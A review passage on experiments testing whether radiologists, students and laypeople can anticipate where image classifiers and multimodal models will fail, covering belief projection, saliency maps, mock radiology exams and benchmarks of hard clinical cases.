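Students were no more likely to describe a group correctly when it looked coherent. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs were right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because the programs select errors. Suppose the network misses the broccoli in 20 of 100 photographs of pizza, the same rate as in other photographs. A program could group 15 of those 20 misses, and a student would conclude that the network can't detect broccoli on pizza.

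The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group from the two programs. All three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the groups, and no two were equivalent for 30%.

Radiologists might do better with chest X-rays because they would recognise a drain or a subtle fracture that a computer science student would overlook. But they could make the same mistake if they looked only at images a program had selected. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues avoided this mistake by labelling drains in all the pneumothorax test cases, including those the network had got right, so they could measure how much worse it did on cases without a drain.

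## Experiments in which people predict a model's errors

The students in Johnson's study described kinds of photograph on which a network might fail. A more direct test is to show a person one case at a time, ask what the model will answer, and compare the prediction with the model's actual answer. Researchers have run many such tests with laypeople and everyday photographs, but very few with clinicians. There appears to be no published experiment in which clinicians predict from a medical image alone whether a model will diagnose it correctly. In the closest experiment, clinicians also had considerable help from the model.

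### Radiologists predicting a network's diagnosis

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, asked seven radiology residents and a medical student to predict how a network would classify chest X-rays. The network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a collapsed lung and reports a collapsed lung if enough pixels have a high probability. Each participant saw eight X-rays. The network was wrong on four of them, with two missed cases and two false alarms.

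For each X-ray, the participant first gave her own diagnosis. She then looked at four other X-rays with their true diagnoses and the network's answers. Finally, she saw the first X-ray again, this time with a saliency map, and predicted the network's answer. A saliency map is a coloured overlay that highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer.

On average, participants predicted six of the eight answers correctly, and none predicted fewer than five. A participant who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed the network would do the same would have scored four.

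However, the help they received could reveal the answer they had to predict. The saliency map in this experiment showed the network's probability for each pixel, and the network computed its diagnosis from those same probabilities. Anyone who saw a large bright patch could infer that the network had reported a collapsed lung.

The four examples also depended on the network's answer. Folke and colleagues chose them with a method called Bayesian Teaching, which scores a set of examples D by

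P(D | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | D) × P(D)

where Θ is the network's answer for the X-ray in question, P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a learner who has seen only those examples would arrive at that answer, and P(D) expresses any prior preference for certain sets. The learner was a program with the same design as the network. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of four X-rays and picked one that led the learner to the network's answer with near certainty. They could do this only after the network had classified the X-ray.

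The experiment therefore tested whether radiologists can work out a network's answer from a map of its calculations, which is easier than anticipating an error. It had no comparison group that made predictions without help, and the sample was small, with eight people making eight predictions each.

### Everyday photographs that fool classifiers

*When will AI misclassify?* (Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, 2023) reports five experiments in which laypeople made unaided predictions about image classifiers' errors. The experiments used "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong although people recognise them easily. For example, a classifier might label a bird that casts a shadow as a sundial.

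In the first experiment, participants accurately predicted which photographs a machine would misclassify. In the next three, they also anticipated which wrong labels it would give. This is a stricter test, because a person can suspect that a machine will misclassify an odd-looking photograph without knowing what label it will get. In all four experiments, participants chose between two options. In the fifth, they saw one photograph at a time, which is closer to how a person would supervise a machine, and they could still anticipate the errors. Nartker and colleagues suggest that ordinary people have a sense of how hard a photograph is to classify.

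In 2019, two of the same researchers, Zhou and Firestone, had similarly concluded that people can anticipate how machines classify images designed to fool them. In the first of eight experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a pinwheel or a bagel. For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and a label taken at random from another pattern.

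*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes this. Its experiments suggest that participants had made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, which worked because the alternative label was often implausible. When the researchers controlled the choice of images and labels, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance. The criticism concerns artificial images, but it also applies to other tests with two options. A participant can do well in these tests by ruling out the less plausible option, but a radiologist reading an X-ray isn't given two options.

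Nartker's results are hard to apply to clinicians, mainly because the images differ. When a classifier mistakes a bird for a sundial, anyone can see the likely cause (the shadow), but a network that reads X-rays may respond to scanner noise or fine detail that a radiologist never notices. The participants were also laypeople, but this matters less. Almost everyone is an expert at recognising birds and umbrellas, so a layperson looking at a photograph is in much the same position as a radiologist looking at an X-ray. However, a radiologist may know things about the model that laypeople do not, such as which diseases its developers trained it to detect.

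Nartker and colleagues also used photographs that machines reliably misclassify, which probably differ from correctly classified ones more clearly than a single model's occasional errors do. Their result may therefore be too optimistic for clinical use. The same may be true of Cino's study, in which dermatologists saw only images that all five networks had classified correctly or all five had misclassified.

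### Why people expect a model to agree with them

People are much worse at predicting errors when they have to say how a classifier will label a particular photograph. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 76 people each saw about 150 photographs and chose which of two labels a network had given each one. They predicted the network's label 85% of the time when it was right but only 33% of the time when it was wrong, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

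Yang and colleagues explain this as belief projection. Participants decided what was in the photograph and assumed the network would give the same answer. Someone who recognised every object and always made this assumption would predict all the network's correct answers and none of its errors. Real participants were closer to this pattern than to random guessing.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tested whether explanations could weaken the assumption. They divided 160 people into four groups of 40, which received no help, saliency maps, examples chosen by Bayesian Teaching, or both maps and examples. The table shows how often a typical participant would predict the network's label, calculated from the coefficients in the paper's statistical model.

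| Help given | Ordinary photographs, network right | Ordinary photographs, network wrong | Natural adversarial photographs, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Saliency maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Saliency maps helped more than examples, presumably because they show when a network is responding to an irrelevant part of the picture. But even with maps, participants predicted the network's errors no better than chance, and every form of help made them somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also reports a significant benefit from maps, but participants who saw them still correctly predicted only 60.7% of a classifier's results.

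*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of such experiments, lists one in which maps made people more likely to agree with a classifier's wrong answers on adversarial images. Also, a program can draw a map only after the model has processed the image, so a clinician who has a map could look at the model's answer instead of predicting it.

Participants without help chose a wrong label far more often when the network was wrong (about 26%) than when it was right (3%). They seem to have had some sense of which photographs were risky, but to have greatly underestimated how often the network would fail. Such a person could do well when asked which of two photographs a machine is more likely to mislabel, but badly when asked whether it will mislabel a given photograph. This could explain the apparent conflict between the first row of the table and Nartker's finding that people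 can anticipate errors on the same kind of photograph. Some of the 26% may not reflect anticipation, because a participant who misidentified the object could have chosen the network's wrong label by accident.

The table also suggests that the selection of images is less of a problem than it seems. Without help, people predicted the network's errors about as well on ordinary photographs as on photographs that machines are known to misclassify. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) describes a pilot study that also found no clear distinction between the two kinds of error.

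Under belief projection, a clinician assumes by default that a model will have difficulty with the same cases she does. A radiologist who assumes this will expect the model to be right whenever she is sure of the diagnosis, and can expect an error only when she is unsure. The assumption is wrong for cases that are hard for the model but not for clinicians, such as most of the X-rays in Elangovan's study on which Gemini was wrong about support devices.

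Expertise may not stop people from projecting their own abilities onto a model. Yang and colleagues found that the gap between predicting correct answers and predicting errors was especially large for familiar categories. Someone who can easily tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier may find it harder to imagine a network confusing them than someone who knows little about dogs would. If the same is true in medicine, a specialist could be worse than a trainee at anticipating errors on cases that specialists find easy. Nobody seems to have tested this.

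The assumption extends beyond images. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted which choices the language model GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. Their average predictions were substantially closer to the choices people made themselves than to GPT-4o's choices.

### An AI system takes a radiology examination

Clinicians could also misjudge a model's overall accuracy. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* (Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues, 2022) compared a commercial tool, Smarturgences, with 26 radiologists who had recently passed this UK examination. In one part, candidates interpret 30 X-rays in 35 minutes and must get 27 right to pass. The Royal College would not release past exam papers, so the researchers used ten mock examinations, with 300 X-rays in total.

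The tool's developers had trained it on X-rays of the chest, limbs and joints, but not of the skull, spine or abdomen. The tool should have declined to interpret 42 of the X-rays. It declined 41 but reported a collapsed lung on the other, a normal X-ray of a child's abdomen. The researchers scored the 41 unanswered X-rays in four ways.

| How the 41 X-rays counted | Correct answers | Accuracy | Examinations passed |
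|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 206 of 259 | 79.5% | 2 of 10 |
| As if the tool had answered "normal" | 232 of 300 | 77.3% | 1 of 10 |
| As if the tool had answered "abnormal" | 221 of 300 | 73.7% | 0 of 10 |
| As wrong | 206 of 300 | 68.7% | 0 of 10 |

Examiners would use the last method for a human candidate who left a question blank. The first method is more relevant to whether clinicians can anticipate failures, because a clinician who knows which body parts the tool covers can predict nearly all of these gaps. The radiologists averaged 85.2% on the full set, and the average radiologist passed four of the ten examinations.

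After each examination, the radiologists rated how well they had done and how well they thought a commercially available AI tool would do. They used a ten-point scale on which 1 meant that all the answers were wrong, 5 that half were right and 10 that all were right. The table compares their average ratings with the results. The tool's accuracy excludes X-rays it did not interpret.

| Examination | Rating of AI | Tool's accuracy | Rating of themselves | Radiologists' accuracy |
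|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 81.5% | 7.0 | 87.2% |
| 2 | 6.1 | 69.6% | 6.5 | 83.8% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 76.0% | 6.8 | 90.6% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 75.0% | 6.1 | 76.9% |
| 5 | 6.1 | 57.7% | 6.2 | 77.8% |
| 6 | 6.5 | 81.5% | 5.8 | 84.4% |
| 7 | 6.6 | 84.6% | 6.2 | 88.7% |
| 8 | 6.2 | 96.3% | 6.3 | 84.6% |
| 9 | 6.3 | 79.3% | 6.4 | 89.9% |
| 10 | 6.4 | 92.0% | 6.2 | 88.1% |

Shelmerdine and colleagues conclude that the radiologists slightly overestimated the tool, because they rated it nearly as highly as themselves and it came second to last among the 27 candidates. This is true only in relative terms. Taken literally, a rating of 6 to 6.6 means that about 60% to 66% of the answers are right, which is lower than the tool's overall accuracy under any of the four scoring methods. The radiologists underrated themselves even more, so the scale is a poor measure of absolute accuracy.

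The ratings also poorly predicted which examinations the tool would do badly on. Average ratings varied by only 0.6 points across the examinations, while the tool's accuracy ranged from 58% to 96%. The examinations on which it was most and least accurate received almost the same average rating (6.2 and 6.1). The radiologists expected AI to beat them on examinations 6, 7 and 10, but the tool beat their average on 8 and 10. Individual radiologists' ratings for most examinations ranged from 1 or 2 to 9.

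These averages do not look like belief projection, because the radiologists gave themselves their lowest rating on examination 6 and gave AI its second-highest. Perhaps they expected a machine to handle what they had found difficult. The question was about a commercial tool in general, so they could not draw on experience with this one. They also rated whole examinations and did not predict individual answers.

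If they had predicted individual answers, the difficulty of the X-rays would have been a useful clue. The table below groups the X-rays that the tool interpreted by how many radiologists were right. The middle row is the totals minus the other two rows.

| Radiologists who were right | X-rays | Tool's errors |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | 148 | 14 (9%) |
| 50% to 90% | 91 | 29 (32%) |
| Fewer than 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) |

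Double-checking the tool on the 111 X-rays in the lower two rows would have covered 39 of its 53 errors, which is much better than the result for support devices in Elangovan's study. However, a radiologist reading a new X-ray doesn't know how 26 colleagues would do on it, and her own doubt is a much rougher measure.

Most of the 14 errors on easy X-rays were false alarms. In one, the tool reported a fractured upper arm in a child whose X-ray all 26 radiologists had correctly called normal. One of the four misses was foreseeable because it was a case of Paget's disease, a bone disorder that the tool's developers had not trained it to detect.

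### Whether people learn from a model's past errors

If people's first guesses are poor, feedback might improve them. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as related to baseball. Participants saw three blocks of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's answer after each photograph. The classifier was right on 14 and wrong on six in every block. In the second and third blocks, one of the two groups also saw the four photographs most similar to the one being judged, according to the classifier's internal numbers.

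| Average correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Feedback and similar photographs | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

A participant who expected the classifier to be right every time would have scored 14. The group given only feedback never reached this score, even though its members correctly identified about 98% of the photographs themselves. They evidently tried to predict errors, but most of those predictions were wrong. One participant wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion." Some of the participants who did better worked out that the playing field and uniforms influenced the classifier more than bats and gloves did.

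The score of 14 is a demanding comparison because false alarms and missed errors count equally. Predicting an error therefore improves the score only if the prediction is right more than half the time. In a hospital, missing a cancer is usually much worse than taking an unnecessary second look at an image, so a radiologist's warnings could be useful even if most were wrong.

Similar photographs helped only slightly, and participants who saw them became worse at recognising baseball themselves, with their accuracy falling from 98.9% to about 93%. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that the way the classifier grouped pictures had influenced how participants grouped them. A radiologist who learned to predict a model in this way might also pick up some of its mistakes.

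Another approach is to tell people where a model fails. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, using GPT-3.5, an early language model, and multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. Twenty participants said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and repeated the task with the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 became better at judging when the model would fail. The gain averaged 20 percentage points among those without graduate-level training in computer science and 11 points among those with it.

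An earlier experiment used the same questions and descriptions but measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. It found no benefit from teaching. Stringham and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure of anticipation, because someone can know that a model will fail and still be unable to answer the question. Their own result is less certain than it looks because the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and no comparison group saw the questions twice without teaching.

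The teaching also made participants worse at anticipating failures on some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 40% for anatomy, though it rose from 13% to 87% for global facts. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to questions they did not fit. A doctor who has learned a list of a model's weaknesses would likewise have to recognise which of her cases they apply to.

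Stringham and colleagues propose two measures of whether a weakness is worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

The invented network A, which relied on chest drains, missed 140 collapsed lungs. Of these, 100 were among the 200 patients without a drain, which gives a coverage of 71% and an error ratio of 1, so this weakness would be well worth teaching. Asymmetries in Hovda's mammograms are less promising to teach. At the lenient threshold, they made up 35% of the missed invasive cancers in the table, but the model missed only 29 and caught 680, an error ratio of 0.04. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5 in their experiments, although they note that lower values may justify a warning in medicine.

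Better models may have fewer error patterns to teach people. On a set of school mathematics problems, five types of problem exceeded the minimum for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, only one type did, accounting for 11.2% of its errors. The remaining errors were spread over types that the model usually got right.

People may also overgeneralize from an error. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports that people treat an AI system's failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that it performs badly in general, even when it does not. A radiologist who sees a tool miss an obvious fracture might then distrust it even on cases it handles well. The effect on behaviour is less clear. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people's expectations of a tool's performance depended on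 whether its errors occurred on easy or hard tasks, but the amount they would pay to use it did not differ significantly.

People also tend to expect an AI system that is good at one thing to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants kept this expectation even after seeing evidence against it. With a tool like Smarturgences, which made most of its errors on bones and joints, a radiologist who has used it on chest X-rays could therefore trust its reading of a foot too much.

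None of these learning experiments involved clinicians or medical images. Alexandra Hodder, a medical student writing for the American College of Radiology in 2025, proposes that hospitals collect their AI systems' misreadings and have residents discuss them in teaching sessions. Hodder offers no data on whether this works. A trial could test it by having residents predict a model's answers on new X-rays before and after the sessions, and comparing them with residents who saw the same X-rays without the model's errors.

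## Test sets of cases that clinicians expect AI to get wrong

When clinicians assemble a test set of cases they expect a diagnostic model to get wrong, they are predicting which kinds of case it will fail on, rather than which single images. The prediction is right only if the model does worse on these cases than on ordinary ones, so a fair test runs the model on both.

### A hospital's list of difficult chest X-rays

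Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Ontario, Canada, was considering a program that classifies chest X-rays as normal or abnormal so that radiologists can read the abnormal ones first. The program's developer reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%. In a 2022 preprint, *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues tested the program on 410 of the hospitals' own X-rays.

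Of the 410 cases, 250 were the most recent in the database, and about half of those were abnormal. The other 160 fell into five categories that the researchers thought might expose weaknesses. Forty were of poor quality, half normal and half abnormal. Forty showed critical findings, 20 showed unusual findings, and 20 showed only one abnormality. The last 40, which the researchers called "spurious correlates", showed a collapsed lung. Half of these had a chest drain and half did not, to test whether the program relied on drains.

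The researchers found most of these X-rays by searching radiologists' reports for words such as "clothing" (for poor quality) or "bullet" (for unusual findings), and a radiologist then confirmed them. They did not use any model's answers to select the X-rays.

| Category | Abnormal X-rays | Sensitivity | Difference from random X-rays (points) | Difference from developer's figure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
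| Random | about 125 | 75.2% | | −20.7 |
| Poor quality | 20 | 80.0% | +4.8 | −15.9 |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% | −22.7 | −43.4 |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50.0% | −25.2 | −45.9 |
| Solitary findings | 20 | 50.0% | −25.2 | −45.9 |
| Collapsed lung with a drain | 20 | 60.0% | −15.2 | −35.9 |
| Collapsed lung without a drain | 20 | 60.0% | −15.2 | −35.9 |

The comparison with the random X-rays confirms only some of the expectations. It is fairer than a comparison with the developer's figure of 95.9%, which makes every expectation look correct because the program did worse than that on everything at this hospital, including the random X-rays.

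Critical, unusual and solitary findings were indeed harder for the program. In each category, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the counts.

Poor image quality did not make the program miss more abnormal X-rays. It may have caused more false alarms, since specificity was 75.0% on the poor-quality X-rays and 82.9% on the randomly selected ones. But only 20 of the poor-quality X-rays were normal, so a difference this size could easily have arisen by chance.

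The program detected 12 of the 20 collapsed lungs with a drain and 12 of the 20 without, so it showed no sign of the expected shortcut. This is weak evidence against a shortcut because there were only 20 X-rays in each group. The confidence interval for each 60% sensitivity runs from 36% to 81%, so the true sensitivities could differ a lot. The program also only had to report that an X-ray was abnormal, so it may have flagged some of these patients for another reason.

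### How the expectations compared with the results

Before the test, Sanayei and colleagues set the lowest sensitivity they would accept in each category: 85% for random X-rays, 80% for critical findings and collapsed lungs, 70% for unusual and solitary findings, and 60% for poor-quality images, because a radiologist might well call those unreliable too. They based the limits partly on how dangerous a miss would be and partly on how hard they expected each category to be. Sensitivity turned out to be highest for the poor-quality images.

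The limits also determined how many X-rays the researchers collected. They calculated how many they would need to show that a program with a true sensitivity of 95% was above the limit. A limit of 85% required 68 abnormal X-rays, but a limit of 70% required only 19. Samples this small can show that a program falls far short of its advertised sensitivity, but they are poorly suited to comparing categories, which a test of the clinicians' expectations requires.

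The researchers ran three other networks on the same X-rays, each trained on a different public collection.

| Sensitivity | Trained on CheXpert | Trained on MIMIC-CXR | Trained on ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.9% | 52.8% | 64.6% |
| Poor quality | 70.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Critical findings | 50.0% | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Unusual findings | 35.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| Solitary findings | 30.0% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
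| Collapsed lung with a drain | 75.0% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Collapsed lung without a drain | 65.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

These networks also did worse on critical, unusual and solitary findings than on random X-rays. On poor-quality images, none missed noticeably more findings, but specificity was 10 to 22 points lower for all three. All four programs raised a false alarm on an X-ray of a patient who had not breathed in fully. Two of the three networks did better on collapsed lungs when the patient had a drain. The third did not, although it was trained on ChestX-ray14, the collection in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found much better performance on patients with drains.

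Two of the expectations that held have simple explanations. A program has more chances to flag an X-ray with several abnormalities. If it detects each abnormality half the time, independently, it will flag 50% of X-rays with one abnormality and 75% of those with two. Sensitivity can therefore be lower for X-rays with a solitary finding even if the program is no worse at detecting that finding. Unusual findings are often ones a program wasn't built to detect, and the developer's program covered only ten conditions of the lungs, their lining and the centre of the chest.

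But expectations about a category of cases are poor predictors of how a program will do on a single case. A radiologist on the team reviewed the programs' output on selected X-rays. All four programs missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency. The developer's program flagged an X-ray of a heart on the right side of the body, but the other three classified it as normal. Three of the four programs flagged an X-ray of a patient with sickle cell disease, but none of the three public networks identified the characteristic bone changes. One of those networks reported an enlarged heart instead.

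The paper's appendix also lists search terms for "uncertain findings", including "equivocal", "borderline" and "subtle", but the paper gives no results for this category. It would have come closest to testing whether a radiologist's doubt about an image predicts a program's errors.

### Seven systems on 32 orthopaedic cases

Newer test sets evaluate multimodal models and use more elaborate traps. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 real cases, mostly from orthopaedics. An orthopaedic surgeon picked cases with a feature that he and other experts expected to mislead the systems, such as a second fracture that is easy to overlook or a history that conflicts with the X-ray. He also graded the answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed his grades.

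The seven systems passed 47 of 224 evaluations (21%). The best passed eight of the 32 cases and the worst passed five, a difference that chance could easily explain. In one of the published cases, a young man had broken his thigh bone and kneecap, and only two systems found both fractures. In another, a woman who had had a knee replacement three years earlier had knee pain after a fall. All seven systems failed this case. Most diagnosed a fracture but differed on which bone was broken.

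The experts seem to have been right, but ClinEdge has no ordinary cases for comparison. If the same systems also failed 79% of routine orthopaedic cases, the experts would have shown no skill in picking hard ones. ClinEdge also has no results from physicians, so we can't tell whether its cases are hard for these systems in particular or for everyone.

The systems' failures influenced some of the questions, although according to the paper, the surgeon did not use those failures to select cases. Eleven of the cases are multiple-choice, and several of the wrong options are answers that systems had given when asked the question without options. The same systems are likely to choose those answers again.

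### Failing on the same cases

All seven systems failed the same 11 of the 32 cases, compared with about six expected from their pass rates if their failures had been independent. On average, two systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, compared with 66.8% expected by chance, which is a moderate overlap (kappa of about 0.23). The excess over chance was far larger for the skin images that five networks had all misdiagnosed, but those networks had similar designs and identical training data.

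The 11 cases involve 10 patients. Six patients appear twice in the benchmark, once with answer options and once without, and one of them accounts for two of the 11 cases. For two others, every system failed one version of the question but two systems passed the other. That leaves eight of the 26 patients for whom no system passed any version. A few of these failures may be technical, because the benchmark counts Perplexity's four uncompleted runs as not passed.

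Whether a system passed could depend as much on the format of the question as on the patient. The only case that all seven systems passed was an open question about a patient with worn vertebrae in the neck. When the same question came with answer options, six of the seven failed. Six patients appeared in both formats, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed with the format. In ten of those 16, the system passed the open question but failed the one with options. A surgeon who judged the difficulty of these cases from the images alone could not have foreseen these changes.

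Most of the systems chose the same wrong option on nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases. Sharma and colleagues attribute the shared failures to similar training data and conclude that asking a second vendor's system "is not really a second opinion". The conclusion is reasonable, although using earlier wrong answers as options probably exaggerates the agreement.

Some of the agreement may also arise because the benchmark counts what happened to the actual patient as the correct answer. This works well for a diagnosis confirmed in surgery, but less well for a choice of treatment. In one published case, a man had injured his pelvis, and the correct answer was to operate from the front. Five systems chose both front and back. The ClinEdge experts considered this too extensive, but without other surgeons' answers, it is hard to know how many would have agreed.

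Because AI systems share some failures, a surgeon who has seen one system overlook a second fracture has some reason to expect another to do the same. On one unpublished hip X-ray, for example, all seven systems missed the same hidden fracture.

### Radiology's Last Exam

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) included human readers in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. They collected difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from radiologists at several institutions, and two experienced radiologists selected 50 cases. Each case had to be complex but have a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The researchers do not describe testing cases on a model and keeping the ones it got wrong.

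Four radiologists, four trainees and five models each gave one diagnosis per case, without patient history. An exact answer scored one point, and a partly correct answer scored half a point. In November 2025, about three months after the first tests, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) added a newer model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

| Reader or model | Score on the same 50 cases |
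|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through its programming interface | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through a web page | 51% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The radiologists who chose these cases correctly expected them to be hard for the models of the time. The cases were also hard for trainees, so a radiologist could have made the same prediction by asking what a beginner would get wrong. The paper gives only averages, so it does not show whether the models and the trainees failed on the same cases.

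The claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro surpassed the trainees is uncertain. The paper also reports the trainees' scores for CT (57%), MRI (58%) and X-rays (53%). All three are higher than their overall score of 45%, which is impossible if they cover the same answers. The average of the three, weighted by the number of cases, would be 56%, about the same as Gemini 3.0 Pro's score.

With such rapid improvement, a list of hard cases can soon be outdated. GPT-5 had mistaken appendicitis for a different bowel problem in one of the 50 cases, but Gemini 3.0 Pro diagnosed it correctly. A radiologist who had learned from the first results to expect failure on such scans would have been wrong three months later.

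A second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and lets readers answer "I don't know". Confident readers gain more points for correct answers and lose more for wrong ones. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. The gap in points is therefore mostly due to the models' confident wrong answers.

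Multimodal models can also give different answers when shown the same image again. Datta and colleagues ran each model three times on the first 50 cases, and the kappa between the scores of two runs averaged 0.64 for GPT-5 and 0.41 for Grok-4. No clinician could perfectly predict such a model's errors from the image, because whether it errs depends partly on the run.

The researchers' reading of GPT-5's reasoning suggested one pattern clinicians could use. On chest images of rare conditions, such as abnormal blood vessels in the lung, the model tended to diagnose common acute conditions, such as pneumonia. The researchers present this as a tendency rather than an established cause, and they didn't measure how often it happened.

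Benchmarks are weaker evidence about whether clinicians can predict models' failures when those failures were used to select the questions. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, built a test of 720 published radiology cases. They removed more than 1,200 cases that several models had all solved from the text alone. When a case had too many wrong options, they preferred to keep those that had fooled an earlier model. The best system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 57.2%. Part of the test's difficulty comes from this filtering, and that part doesn't show that the radiologists who wrote the cases predicted where models would fail.

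### When the easy cases are the problem

ClinEdge and Radiology's Last Exam consist entirely of cases that clinicians chose for their difficulty. *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* (Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) also includes easy cases. It covers 300 patients with a mouth abnormality, each with a photograph, a short history and a biopsy result. Two senior clinicians rated every case easy, medium or hard before anyone had seen the model's or the experts' answers. Easy cases were common conditions with typical features, and hard ones were rare or ambiguous.

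Two specialists then gave their diagnoses, and the researchers combined them. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered each case three times. It received a direct question, an instruction to reason step by step, or an instruction to criticise its first answer and revise it if necessary.

| Clinicians' rating | Experts | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89% | 43% | 68% | 57% |
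| Medium | 75% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Hard | 25% | 33% | 33% | 25% |

The experts outperformed the model most clearly on the easy cases and did no better than it on the hard ones. When asked the question directly, the model did worse on easy cases than on medium ones. Hassanein and colleagues suggest that it may overthink obvious cases, but this fits poorly with their results, because the model did better on easy cases when they told it to reason step by step.

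The result may rest on far fewer than 300 cases. Overall accuracy differed by six percentage points between the direct question and step-by-step reasoning, which would be 18 cases out of 300. But in the paper's paired comparison, only one of the two methods was right in just six cases, split four to two. That net difference of two cases is 6% of about 33, and the overall accuracies also fit a total of 33. If that was the real number, there were only about nine easy cases, and the experts got about two more of them right than the best version of the model.

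Even so, the study shows how a test set of hard cases can mislead. If the researchers had tested the model only on the cases rated hard, they would have concluded that it was as good as the experts and missed the cases in which an expert's review was most useful.

In Radiology's Last Exam, by contrast, radiologists did much better than the models on hard cases. The two studies used different kinds of hard case. Datta and colleagues excluded any image without a clear diagnosis, which left cases that beginners find difficult but experts can solve. Many of the hard cases in the oral study were probably intrinsically difficult, since experts got three-quarters of them wrong from the photograph and history. A clinician who expects a model to fail on "hard cases" would need to specify whether she means cases that are hard for beginners or intrinsically difficult ones.

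### Errors that nobody thought to include

When a model fails on cases that clinicians expected it to get wrong, those predictions were right. But the share of the model's errors that clinicians predicted also depends on how often it fails on other cases. Suppose clinicians list kinds of cases that make up 500 of a hospital's 10,000 cases, and a model gets 250 of those 500 wrong. The table shows two possible results for the other 9,500.

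| Error rate on the other 9,500 cases | Errors on listed cases | Errors on other cases | Share of errors on listed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 | 95 | 72% |
| 10% | 250 | 950 | 21% |

A test that included only listed cases would show a 50% error rate in both situations, even though the clinicians anticipated most of the errors in one and overlooked nearly four-fifths in the other.

The Canadian hospital may have been closer to the second situation. It does about 40,000 studies a year, and Sanayei and colleagues estimate that collecting all 100 X-rays that were of poor quality or had critical or unusual findings would take more than a year. If the hospital sees only about 100 of these a year, the developer's program would miss fewer than 50 abnormal ones. It would miss about 5,000 abnormal X-rays in total if, as in the random sample, half of all studies were abnormal and it missed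 a quarter of those. Many cases surely didn't match the search terms, but even ten times as many of these X-rays would account for less than a tenth of the misses. X-rays with a single abnormality are probably much more common and could account for more, but a radiologist can't know that an X-ray has only one until she has read it.

Someone also has to notice a case before it can be included in a test set of expected hard cases. The Canadian researchers searched radiologists' reports, so they could not find abnormalities that the radiologist had overlooked or routine-looking X-rays that nobody had described as difficult. The problem with chest drains also involved a hidden subgroup, which a radiologist noticed only after reviewing a network's errors.

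The oral diagnosis study avoids this problem because clinicians rated every case in advance. The cases they rated hard made up 36% of the total and accounted for 46% to 53% of the model's errors, depending on the instruction. The cases they rated easy accounted for 20% to 31%. If these proportions are right, a clinic that double-checked the model only on cases rated hard would miss about half of the model's errors.

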